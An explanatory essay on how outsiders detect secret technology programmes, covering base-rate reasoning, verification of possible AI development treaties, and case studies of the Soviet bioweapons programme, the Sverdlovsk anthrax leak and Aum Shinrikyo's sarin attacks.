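# How outsiders can detect the secret development of powerful technologies

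## What there is to detect, and what counts as evidence

In a covert project, a sponsor develops a technology and hides the work from outsiders. The sponsor may be a government, a company or a criminal group, and the technology may be a weapon, a medical procedure or an AI system. In the twentieth century, the Soviet Union built biological weapons in violation of a treaty, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

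Open monitoring means watching for secret projects with information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, permits, trade records, publications and news. It usually works alongside other sources. Governments can collect information remotely with spy satellites and intercepted communications, known as national technical means, without permission from the state they are watching. Inspectors have a legal right to enter some sites, and insiders know things that nobody outside can see. How much open monitoring can detect depends on what traces a project leaves and how many innocent activities leave the same traces.

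### Who hides a project

Some governments hide a project because it breaks a promise. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, all but ten states have committed by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to make sure that these states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each state must report its nuclear facilities, and a facility it leaves out is called an undeclared site. The reporting requirement helps outsiders a good deal, because an undeclared site is a breach even if they never find a bomb.

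Ten governments have made no such promise. Five are recognised nuclear powers, and the other five belong to no nuclear nonproliferation treaty. A secret programme in one of those last five may frighten its neighbours, but it doesn't break any such treaty, and inspectors have no general right to look for it.

A criminal group breaks the law of the country it works in, so that country's police, with their search warrants and informants, are among the watchers. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) that modern weapons let small nations and even "subnational groups" kill on a scale once possible for only a few states. Such groups are usually small and, just as important, may be unknown until they act. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a study of possible bans on such research, Scher (2026) distinguishes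 secret state projects, established companies and rogue academics, and observes that the watcher's task changes with the suspect. Watchers of a known company need to find out what its staff are doing, while the main difficulty with a hidden project is learning that it exists.

Here, "rogue government" means any government that runs a covert project, whoever its allies are. Politicians tend to use the phrase only for adversaries.

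### The traces, and who sees them

Specialists call an observable trace of an activity a signature. Examples include heat, power use, purchases, chemical residue and a change in who publishes. Signatures tend to appear in a rough order as a project grows.

The first thing to detect is the recruitment of specialists. Colleagues notice when a specialist leaves for an unknown institute, and journalists and outside researchers can sometimes notice too. A recruitment is stronger evidence when the skill is rare. The Office of Technology Assessment's companion volume, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), judged that nuclear weapons take a wide range of expertise and that a few veterans of the Soviet programme could significantly speed up a newcomer's work. Industrial microbiologists and organic chemists, by contrast, were widely available, so hiring one is very weak evidence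 of a weapons programme.

Anyone recruited to a secret project could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher treats this as a direct model for rewarding people who report secret AI projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less sure how well such rewards would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

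A secret project also spends money, which suppliers and banks see before anyone else. The amount varies widely by technology. The Office of Technology Assessment put the cheapest open route to one nuclear bomb a year at about $200 million, and a larger clandestine programme at $2 billion to $10 billion. It thought a plant for a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million. On these estimates, the clandestine nuclear programme would leave a financial trail at least 200 times as large as the biological plant's.

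Customs officers can look for a surge in imports of specialised equipment that no known facility explains, and banks in many countries must report suspicious payments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes an American bank's report from the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. Most customs and bank records are closed to the public, so journalists rely on the less detailed information in company registries, trade databases and court files.

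Open monitoring works best on buildings. Commercial satellites now resolve details smaller than a metre, and in 2024 the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used such images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. However, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that methods for detecting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a buried data centre from other underground work. Utilities can also see when a site draws heavy power day and night, as a data centre does, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes among the customers with similar demand.

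Emissions can provide much stronger evidence, but someone has to get close enough to collect them. Chemical warfare agents have almost no civilian use, so finding one in a factory sample is a clear sign of weapons work. Inspectors need considerable access to take the right sample, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that some of the agents' breakdown products also come from ordinary commercial chemicals. The full set of breakdown products from one production process is much more distinctive than any single one. Leaks can also leave biochemical evidence in workers and in nearby plants and animals, so a local doctor, vet or reporter may notice signs of a leak before any intelligence agency does.

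Weapons tests are hard to hide. A network of 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear explosions and samples the air for their particles, and states track each other's missile flights by radar. The Office of Technology Assessment expected outsiders to detect most explosions of a kiloton or more. It also noted that a state can field a workable nuclear weapon without testing one, so the absence of a detected test is weak evidence that a state isn't developing one.

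Outsiders can look for evidence in published research. The IAEA systematically collects scientific literature as part of its safeguards work, and Scher thinks the practice would also work for AI, where people who reject a ban might keep publishing out of conviction. A lack of publications can also be evidence, as when papers on nuclear fission disappeared from physics journals during the Second World War.

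The last stage is use, which victims, hospitals, police and the press all see. By then the warning has little value, unless the owner uses the tool many times. A criminal who uses an AI company's online service leaves records with that company from the first attempt, but one who runs an open-weight model does not, because the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model unseen.

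These watchers depend on each other. Baker concludes that the IAEA finds suspected undeclared sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and that it has no comparable process of its own. For AI, Baker and colleagues count satellite images and open sources among the "less robust" supplements to insiders, interviews, intelligence work and checks on chips. Open monitoring is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but on this evidence it more often suggests where to investigate than establishes what is there.

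### The inputs to AI

AI fits this list less well than weapons do. Its progress depends on chips, algorithms and data. The chips supply compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart give 130 megawatts for 100,000, which is a little more per chip. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

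The unit measures performance, so the power needed per unit falls as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure of about 1.6 times more performance per watt each year. Five years at that rate would cut the electricity needed for the same compute to about a tenth, which would also shrink the signature.

Algorithms and data are even harder to detect. According to Scher, data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Scher cites an analysis of two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind them on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too few for any known method to find reliably. Many ideas that work at that scale fail in larger systems, so a project has to run bigger experiments to reach the frontier, which makes it easier to detect. It also needs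 researchers with rare skills. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor, although monitoring them would become less useful if AI systems took over most of the research.

### Capability and purpose

Most of these signatures show what a sponsor can do, but very few show what it intends to do. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote of chemical weapons, "Intent cannot be inferred directly from capability."

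Outsiders can detect a capability more easily than its purpose, partly because a capability consists of machines, buildings and stocks, which cameras and customs officers can count. To learn the purpose, outsiders need documents, intercepted messages or someone who talks. Many technologies also have both permitted and forbidden uses, and an owner can change the purpose of a facility long after building it. Until the owner decides to make weapons, there is no weapons purpose to discover. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that some multipurpose chemical plants could switch from pesticides or flame retardants to nerve agents in weeks or months.

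Nuclear sites are the exception, as much because of law as physics. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty other than the recognised nuclear powers may not run a facility that handles nuclear material outside safeguards, apart from military uses such as submarine propulsion. If outsiders find one, an illegal weapons programme is the likely explanation. Baker notes that, in general, an unreported facility is suspicious largely because the state had a duty to report it. The same building in a country with no such duty would be much weaker evidence of its owner's intentions, so declaration rules make detection more informative in a way that better cameras cannot.

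AI data centres currently resemble chemical plants in that the same equipment can serve permitted or forbidden purposes. The chips that answer customers' questions can also train a forbidden model, and Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. When no single sign is decisive, analysts have to combine several. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a set of indicators from many sources could be highly suggestive even for chemical weapons.

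### Why most alarms are false

That number is the base rate, which is how common covert projects are among all the sites or groups examined, before considering any clue. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial sites, and exactly one conceals a covert project. An analyst screens all of them with a test, perhaps of satellite images, that flags 95 percent of sites that conceal a project and 1 percent of sites that don't.

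There are 99,999 innocent sites, and 1 percent of them is about 1,000. The one hidden site has a 95 percent chance of joining them on the list, so it contributes 0.95 of a site on average. The chance that any given flagged site is the hidden one is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999.99) ≈ 0.00095,

or about 0.1 percent. Roughly 1,000 of the flags are false alarms, warnings of a covert project that does not exist. If the country had no hidden site at all, the list would look almost exactly the same.

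The test is still useful. It cuts the search from 100,000 sites to 1,000, and a flag multiplies the odds that a site is hidden by 95 (95 percent divided by 1 percent), though those odds were very low to begin with. The analyst can then apply a second clue of the same quality, such as purchase records, and keep only the sites that trigger both. If the clues are independent, 1 percent of the 1,000 innocent sites remain, which leaves ten, and the odds rise by another factor of 95.

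| Clues a site must trigger | Innocent sites left | Chance that the hidden site is still listed | Chance that a listed site is the hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,999 | 100% | 0.001% |
| One | about 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Two | about 10 | 90% | 8% |
| Three | about 0.1 | 86% | 90% |

A site that shows two good clues has a one-in-twelve chance of being the real one. That is enough to justify sending an inspector but far too little to support an accusation. Requiring more clues also raises the risk of rejecting the real site, from 5 percent with one clue to 14 percent with three.

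This result depends mostly on the two clues being independent. Suppose large cooling equipment can trigger both, so that half of the innocent sites that trigger the first also trigger the second. Then 500 innocent sites remain on the list instead of ten, and the chance that a listed site is the hidden one stays below 0.2 percent. Two analysts' readings of the same satellite image count as one clue, while a satellite image and an insider's account are much closer to two.

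Inspectors already work in roughly this way. Baker describes using cheap methods with many false positives to pick out suspect places, then costly, more reliable ones to determine whether the suspicions are correct. He compares this to pooled blood tests. The base rate also helps explain why some technologies are much harder to police than others. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that there are hundreds of times as many civilian chemical plants as nuclear facilities. The same test applied to chemical plants would therefore produce hundreds of times as many false alarms.

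### In time, and believed

Detection lag is the time between the start of a covert project and its discovery by outsiders. A five-year lag leaves outsiders ten years to respond to a project that takes fifteen, but a project that takes three would be finished before they discovered it. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for warning that is both "reliable" and "early", meaning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

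The IAEA uses this comparison to schedule its inspections. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into a weapon and inspects often enough to detect a diversion before the weapon could be finished, typically every one, three or twelve months. This works only if the estimates are accurate, and critics whom Baker cites dispute the IAEA's figures. They argue that modern equipment enriches uranium faster than the timetable assumes, and that a bomb may need only a half to an eighth of the material that the IAEA treats as significant.

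The record so far is mixed. The older safeguards system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. But by Baker's count, every one of those weapons programmes was discovered by outsiders or abandoned by its sponsor before it produced a nuclear weapon. Any such count unavoidably leaves out projects that nobody found, so the true average detection lag may be longer than the average for known projects.

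A discovery also has to persuade people who can act on it. Their doubts seem reasonable because, as the base-rate calculation shows, most alarms of this kind are false. Repeated false alarms also make the next one easier to dismiss. Intelligence agencies find it especially hard to persuade others because they cannot show their methods and other countries suspect them of serving their own governments. Baker suggests that an IAEA investigation is therefore useful even when an agency already knows about a site, because the inspectors' finding can have international credibility that the agency's claim lacks. The IAEA can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council if it cannot verify that the state is complying, even without proof of a weapon. In practice, it appears to wait until the evidence of a serious violation is fairly clear, which makes its reports easier to believe but delays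 action.

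## The Soviet biological weapons programme, hidden for two decades

Biological weapons have no counterpart to the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that 189 states now belong to the convention and that no independent body has the power to check on them. The Soviet Union signed at the start, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Outsiders suspected a violation about eight years after the signing, but took about seventeen years to learn how big the programme was.

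### A treaty with little to check

Whether a laboratory breaks the treaty depends mostly on what its work is for. Article I lets a state keep dangerous microbes if their types and quantities have a protective or other peaceful justification, such as testing a vaccine, but it sets no numerical limits. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* points out that research on defence against biological weapons also remains legal. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and even inspectors with full access would have struggled to apply such a rule.

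The Biological Weapons Convention did not require members to declare their laboratories, so an undeclared laboratory, unlike an undeclared nuclear site, was not itself a violation. A government that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the late 1980s members began to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody verifies these reports, and many governments don't send them.

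### Biopreparat

*The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) traces the programme back to the 1920s. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, dates a massive expansion to the time when the Soviet government was signing the treaty, and describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. Estimates put its workforce in the tens of thousands.

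Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, which the Soviet government created in the early 1970s. Officially it was a civilian enterprise that developed vaccines and medicines, and it did some of that work. This gave most of the programme's observable signs an innocent explanation, because a real pharmaceutical company would also hire microbiologists, buy laboratory equipment and put up large buildings. The Ministry of Defence also kept its own closed laboratories.

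The Soviet leadership may have been responding partly to American disinformation. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, but its intelligence operatives then spread false stories that it continued in secret. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that Soviet officials believed the stories and increased production of an anthrax weapon as a result. Without inspections, the Soviet government had no trusted way to confirm that the American programme had closed.

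### An outbreak with two explanations

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, rarely, by inhaling spores. Sverdlovsk had a military microbiology laboratory called Compound 19.

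The first report to reach the West came six months later, in a short article in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with close ties to Soviet émigrés (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The article mentioned a germ accident with thousands of deaths but gave no details. Early in 1980 the same paper reported that an explosion at a secret military installation near Sverdlovsk had released anthrax spores the previous April and killed about a thousand people. The newspaper was right about the disease, the month and the military source. But there is no good evidence of an explosion, and its death toll was about fifteen times too high.

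American intelligence agencies had also collected scattered reports of a factory accident, and officials in the Carter administration suspected a leak from a weapons laboratory. The Soviet government answered angrily that the victims had eaten tainted meat. Some influential American scientists found this explanation believable, according to PBS Frontline.

They had decent reasons. Soviet doctors counted 156 outbreaks of anthrax among animals in the region between 1949 and 1978, or about five a year, so the disease alone was weak evidence of a weapons accident. Livestock south of the city did die of anthrax that spring, and Soviet veterinary and medical journals described the deaths in 1980. During the outbreak, local newspapers warned people about uninspected meat, and officials burned meat at highway checkpoints.

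In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak presented their figures in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said that all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for access to the city, attended with several colleagues. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that they found the physicians' case plausible but wanted more evidence from patients and autopsies.

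Einsel, an American intelligence official, was less impressed. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a secret 1988 memo, he observed that nobody had reported such a cluster of sixty-odd cases before or since. He also found it surprising that Soviet health authorities, who normally worked much faster, had needed six weeks to contain the epidemic.

By then the two sides agreed on the disease, the city and the approximate number of deaths, but not on whether the victims had swallowed or inhaled the bacteria. The evidence on that question was inside the Soviet Union.

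### How the 1994 study found the source

Meselson's team finally worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Local medical officials said the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced together the cases from other sources. It had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and it interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of them, along with nine survivors or their relatives. It also read gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. From these sources it gathered data on 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

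Russian pathologists had already concluded from the autopsies that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. To find out where this happened, the team needed to know where each patient had been before falling ill.

Five patients were especially useful for dating the exposure. They lived and worked in unaffected parts of the area, but all had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to the laboratory. The classes began on Monday 2 April, as one reservist's diary confirmed, and the men went home every evening. If they inhaled the spores at or near the base, they did so in the daytime that week.

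The team then mapped the probable daytime location of the 66 patients whose home and workplace it knew. It put most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. Fifty-seven patients fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived inside it, and the team counted them at home, raising the total to 60. That choice favoured the team's hypothesis, but even without it 86 percent of the patients were in the strip. Three of the remaining six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them there.

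Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther south, along the same line as the strip. The farthest village was about 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

Finally, the team compared this line with wind records from the city's airport. Between the reservists' first class and the first recorded human illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April, from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. Winds from that direction made up less than 2 percent of reports for the rest of the month. The team concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

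Tainted meat can't easily explain this pattern. Infected meat would have spread through shops and households, so the cases would be unlikely to lie along the path of one day's wind across a city and six villages. The evidence also came from largely separate sources (families' memories, veterinary reports and an airport weather station), so a single mistake is unlikely to have produced all of it.

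Critics in Russia objected that people kept falling ill for weeks after the wind had changed. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, some victims stayed well for up to 43 days. Earlier estimates of the incubation period in humans, based on very little data, were two to six days. The team pointed to experiments in which anthrax spores survived in monkeys' lungs for many weeks. A long incubation period would also explain the six-week epidemic that had puzzled Einsel. Nobody has explained why none of the patients was younger than 24.

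Meselson told a reporter that the result was "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. It was very strong evidence of where the anthrax came from, but much weaker evidence of a weapons programme. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have escaped, so the size of the leak was not evidence of large-scale production. The paper did not establish what work the laboratory was doing or what caused the release.

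Genetic analysis did not establish the purpose either. Miller's *Anthrax mystery* describes how Paul Keim's group later sequenced the bacteria from two victims' preserved tissue. Keim called the bacteria "an ordinary strain", similar to ones Soviet and Chinese scientists had used for vaccines.

### What the defectors and the visits added

The best evidence of Biopreparat's purpose came from two insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a cover for weapons work and that the programme was far larger than Western governments had assumed. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief, a more senior post than Pasechnik's. He moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

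Alibek also told PBS Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak happened because workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. This fits the map of cases, but his account is second-hand because he had not worked at Compound 19. Defectors can also exaggerate to seem useful to their hosts, which is one reason it mattered that a second senior insider supported Pasechnik's central claim.

Pasechnik's information led the American and British governments to press the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for access. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts restricted what the experts could see and denied having an offensive programme, but the experts left more suspicious because the equipment and production capacity they found seemed excessive for the medical work the hosts described.

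A Soviet team that included Alibek visited American sites that December. Alibek later wrote that the trip convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, so the visit seems to have ended a false alarm that had lasted two decades.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in April 1992. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September the American, British and Russian governments agreed to visit each other's biological sites. Visits to non-military sites followed, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to military ones, and Western inspectors never got into Compound 19.

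The visits could therefore confirm that Biopreparat had far more capacity than its official work explained, but not that the military laboratories had stopped weapons work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded. Some Russian officials still defend the meat story, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

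### Undetectable, or seen and discounted?

One view is that outsiders had almost no chance of detecting the programme. Biological work is a severe case of dual use, because a laboratory can use the same skills and much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Even an honest tour of Biopreparat would have shown visitors real medical research. The remaining clues were mismatches, such as a plant too large for its stated product or a health institute with unusual military secrecy. An outsider has to know a site well to notice these.

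The other view is that outsiders saw signs of the programme but discounted them. An émigré newspaper reported the accident within a year, and American officials suspected the right laboratory. In January 1984, more than five years before Pasechnik defected, the US government formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty.

The accusation persuaded so few people partly because of the accuser's record. In 1981 the United States had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, citing samples of "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists argued that the samples were mostly bee droppings. Anyone who had followed that dispute had a reason to be cautious about Sverdlovsk, where the evidence was partly secret and the alternative explanation was a common local disease.

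Each view seems right about a different part of the programme. The Sverdlovsk leak was detectable, and much of the evidence that eventually explained it was available outside Russia. The team got its wind records from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, and bought its satellite photograph from a commercial supplier. It also needed the victims' addresses and workplaces, which it could get only by going to the city and asking. Independent scientists with the same access in 1980 could probably have identified the source within months.

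But they would still have found only one leaking laboratory. Outsiders had no comparable accident to investigate in Biopreparat's network of institutes, and its scale became clear only when someone who had helped to run it talked. In 1988 the Federation of American Scientists published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, together with a call for the US and Soviet governments to open their declared biological defence facilities to each other's scientists. This would have helped only a little, because the Soviet government could have accepted and still hidden its undeclared work.

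### Accusations today

The US government still publishes an annual assessment of other countries' compliance with the treaty. In the 2025 edition, it raised concerns about four countries, with more confidence about some than others (U.S. State Department, 2025).

| Country | American finding | What the government has declared |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | "Nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research each year |
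| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | One report, in 1990, with nothing to declare |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes | Two incomplete reports since 2011; earlier ones denied having a biodefence programme |
| China | Has done work with possible weapons uses; had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s | Annual reports since 1989, none of which mentions an offensive programme |

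All four governments deny having biological weapons programmes. The Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed an earlier edition of the State Department's report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Some American specialists have made a similar complaint. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence.

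The 2025 edition does include some details that outsiders can check, such as multimillion-dollar renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. Satellite images can show the construction but not whether it is meant for defence or attack. The State Department concedes that it has difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted medical and defensive work from prohibited work.

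In June 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that newly declassified American documents supported its own allegations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied the pathogens that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public-health laboratories study these too, so the map is weak evidence of weapons work. The building work at Sergiyev Posad calls for the same caution, but there is more reason to suspect Russia, because it inherited a proven programme and never let outsiders inspect the military sites.

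Ukraine denies the Russian allegations. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about such a violation, and the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation that November, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a Russian news report from September 2026. The treaty's members set up a working group in December 2022 to recommend improvements, including on verification, but they have not yet created an inspectorate that could examine either side's claims.

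## Aum Shinrikyo: a private group's weapons programme that was noticed too late

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that made nerve gas and tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that the attack eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. Unlike the Soviet programme, which had closed military sites and a security service to protect it, Aum worked in a democracy with a free press. Its neighbours were close enough to smell the fumes, yet police did not search its main compound until two days after the attack.

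Most of the detail comes from two investigations. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, appeared seven months after the attack. The staff had police records and subpoenaed documents, but they worked before most of the trials and could not confirm many press claims, especially about Russia. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues had better access to the people involved for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes their extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

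### Money, scientists and company names

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987 and preached that a coming war would destroy most of the world. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which brought large tax breaks. Over the next six years its assets grew from about $4.3 million to about $1 billion, according to the Senate staff report. Followers handed over their savings, and the group also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants. By 1995 it had perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia.

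Some of the Japanese members were scientists. Hideo Murai, a physicist, ran a "ministry" of science and technology that reportedly had more than 300 members. The chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum's laboratories were better than his university's. Neither man's joining would have alarmed an outsider much, since many young graduates join religious groups.

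Companies under Aum's control did much of the buying. One member ran two chemical companies in Japan, and Aum made purchases abroad in the name of a computer retailer called Maha Posya. Orders for chemicals look normal when they come from a chemical company, much as Biopreparat's vaccine work made its fermenters look normal.

Aum's biological weapons work failed. At the launch of the 2011 study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Members later told police that they had released anthrax from their Tokyo headquarters in June 1993. The failure kept the programme hidden, because hospitals had no anthrax patients to report.

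### The clues in order of date

The Senate staff date Aum's chemical weapons research to 1993, so outsiders had about two years to discover it before the Tokyo attack. Most entries below come from the Senate staff's chronology and the accompanying chapters.

| Date | Clue | Who had it | Why it did not stop the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Families report kidnappings and assaults. In November their lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, disappears with his wife and baby son | Families and police | Police were reluctant to investigate a religion, and members confessed to the murders only in 1995 |
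| June 1993 | About 100 people in Tokyo's Koto ward complain of fumes from a building linked to Aum | Residents, then city inspectors | Inspectors arrived after the group had removed the evidence |
| August 1993 | Zygo, an American company, becomes suspicious of an order for a laser measuring instrument | Zygo, then US export licensing authorities | The sale fell through, but US agencies did not recognise the group as a threat |
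| September 1993 | Australian customs officers find acids and other chemicals in the group's luggage | Customs and federal police | Two members said the acid was for gold mining and paid small fines |
| April 1994 | Asahara claims in a public sermon that aircraft are spraying his followers with poison gas, and mentions sarin | Anyone who heard or read it | It sounded like a delusion, and the public did not know that Aum itself had released sarin in March, in a failed attempt to kill a rival sect's leader that Zanders describes |
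| 27 June 1994 | Sarin kills seven people in the city of Matsumoto | Police, doctors and the press | Suspicion fell on a local man |
| 9 July 1994 | A strong smell spreads from Aum's main compound, and nearby plants reportedly die | Residents and local police | The group refused to let police in, and they did not pursue it |
| Late 1994 | Soil from near the compound contains residue from sarin | Police | They did not search the compound |
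| December 1994 and January 1995 | Members attack critics and opponents with VX, another nerve agent, killing one man | Victims, hospitals and police | Most outsiders learned of Aum's part only after the Tokyo attack |
| 1 January 1995 | The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reports the soil finding | The public, including Aum | Police still did not search, and the group began to destroy evidence |
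| January 1995 | Kyle Olson, an outside analyst, predicts a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | Readers of his analysis | He blamed terrorists but did not name a group |
| 15 March 1995 | Three cases containing liquid, fans and batteries turn up in Kasumigaseki subway station | Authorities in Tokyo | The main attack came five days later, on trains heading for the same station |

A Journeyman Pictures documentary describes how neighbours of an Aum site in Koto, Tokyo, took about a thousand photographs over several months. City inspectors took another fortnight to follow up their complaints. The residents did open monitoring well, but they could not enter the building or test what was inside.

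### Matsumoto and the wrong suspect

Late on 27 June 1994, gas drifted through open windows in a residential part of Matsumoto, about 160 kilometres west of Tokyo. It killed seven people and injured more than 200 by one Senate staff count and more than 500 by another. Suspicion fell on a former chemical salesman who kept various chemicals at home. He was thought to have released the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller for his garden.

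None of the compounds in the suspect's house could have caused the poisoning. Many households keep garden chemicals, so finding some near the release was very weak evidence against him. Investigators also found traces of sarin where witnesses had seen people in a vehicle releasing a gas. The false suspicion of him drew attention away from a real covert project.

The attackers' motive was partly on the public record. Three judges who lived in a dormitory within about ten metres of the release were hearing a fraud case that landowners had brought against Aum. Their verdict was due on 19 July, but all three fell ill and the court postponed it. Tsuchiya later told police that the attack was intended to cause this delay. In June 1994 the lawsuit would have been reason enough to question Aum, but hardly enough to arrest anyone, because judges deal with many unhappy litigants.

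Twelve days after the Matsumoto attack, a smell came from Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, near Mount Fuji. The group apparently feared that police would find the truck it had used in Matsumoto, so it took the truck apart. The police left without entering the compound, and so lost physical evidence that could have linked the smell to the attack.

The soil residue was much stronger evidence than a smell. It showed that someone had handled a nerve agent near the compound, and there were few plausible suspects. But Aum already claimed that others were gassing its followers, so it had a ready answer to the Yomiuri's report. To prove a crime, police still needed to find out who had made the sarin and where. The obvious way to find out was a search, which police carried out eleven weeks after the newspaper report.

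### Why nobody joined the clues

Japan's police forces are organised by prefecture, the country's main unit of local government. Sakamoto's disappearance fell to the force in Kanagawa, the Matsumoto attack to Nagano, the smell at the compound to Yamanashi and the fatal VX attack to Osaka. Each force had evidence from one part of the case, and most of that evidence had an innocent or local explanation on its own. A detective in Nagano was even less likely to hear about a customs fine in Perth than about evidence from another prefecture.

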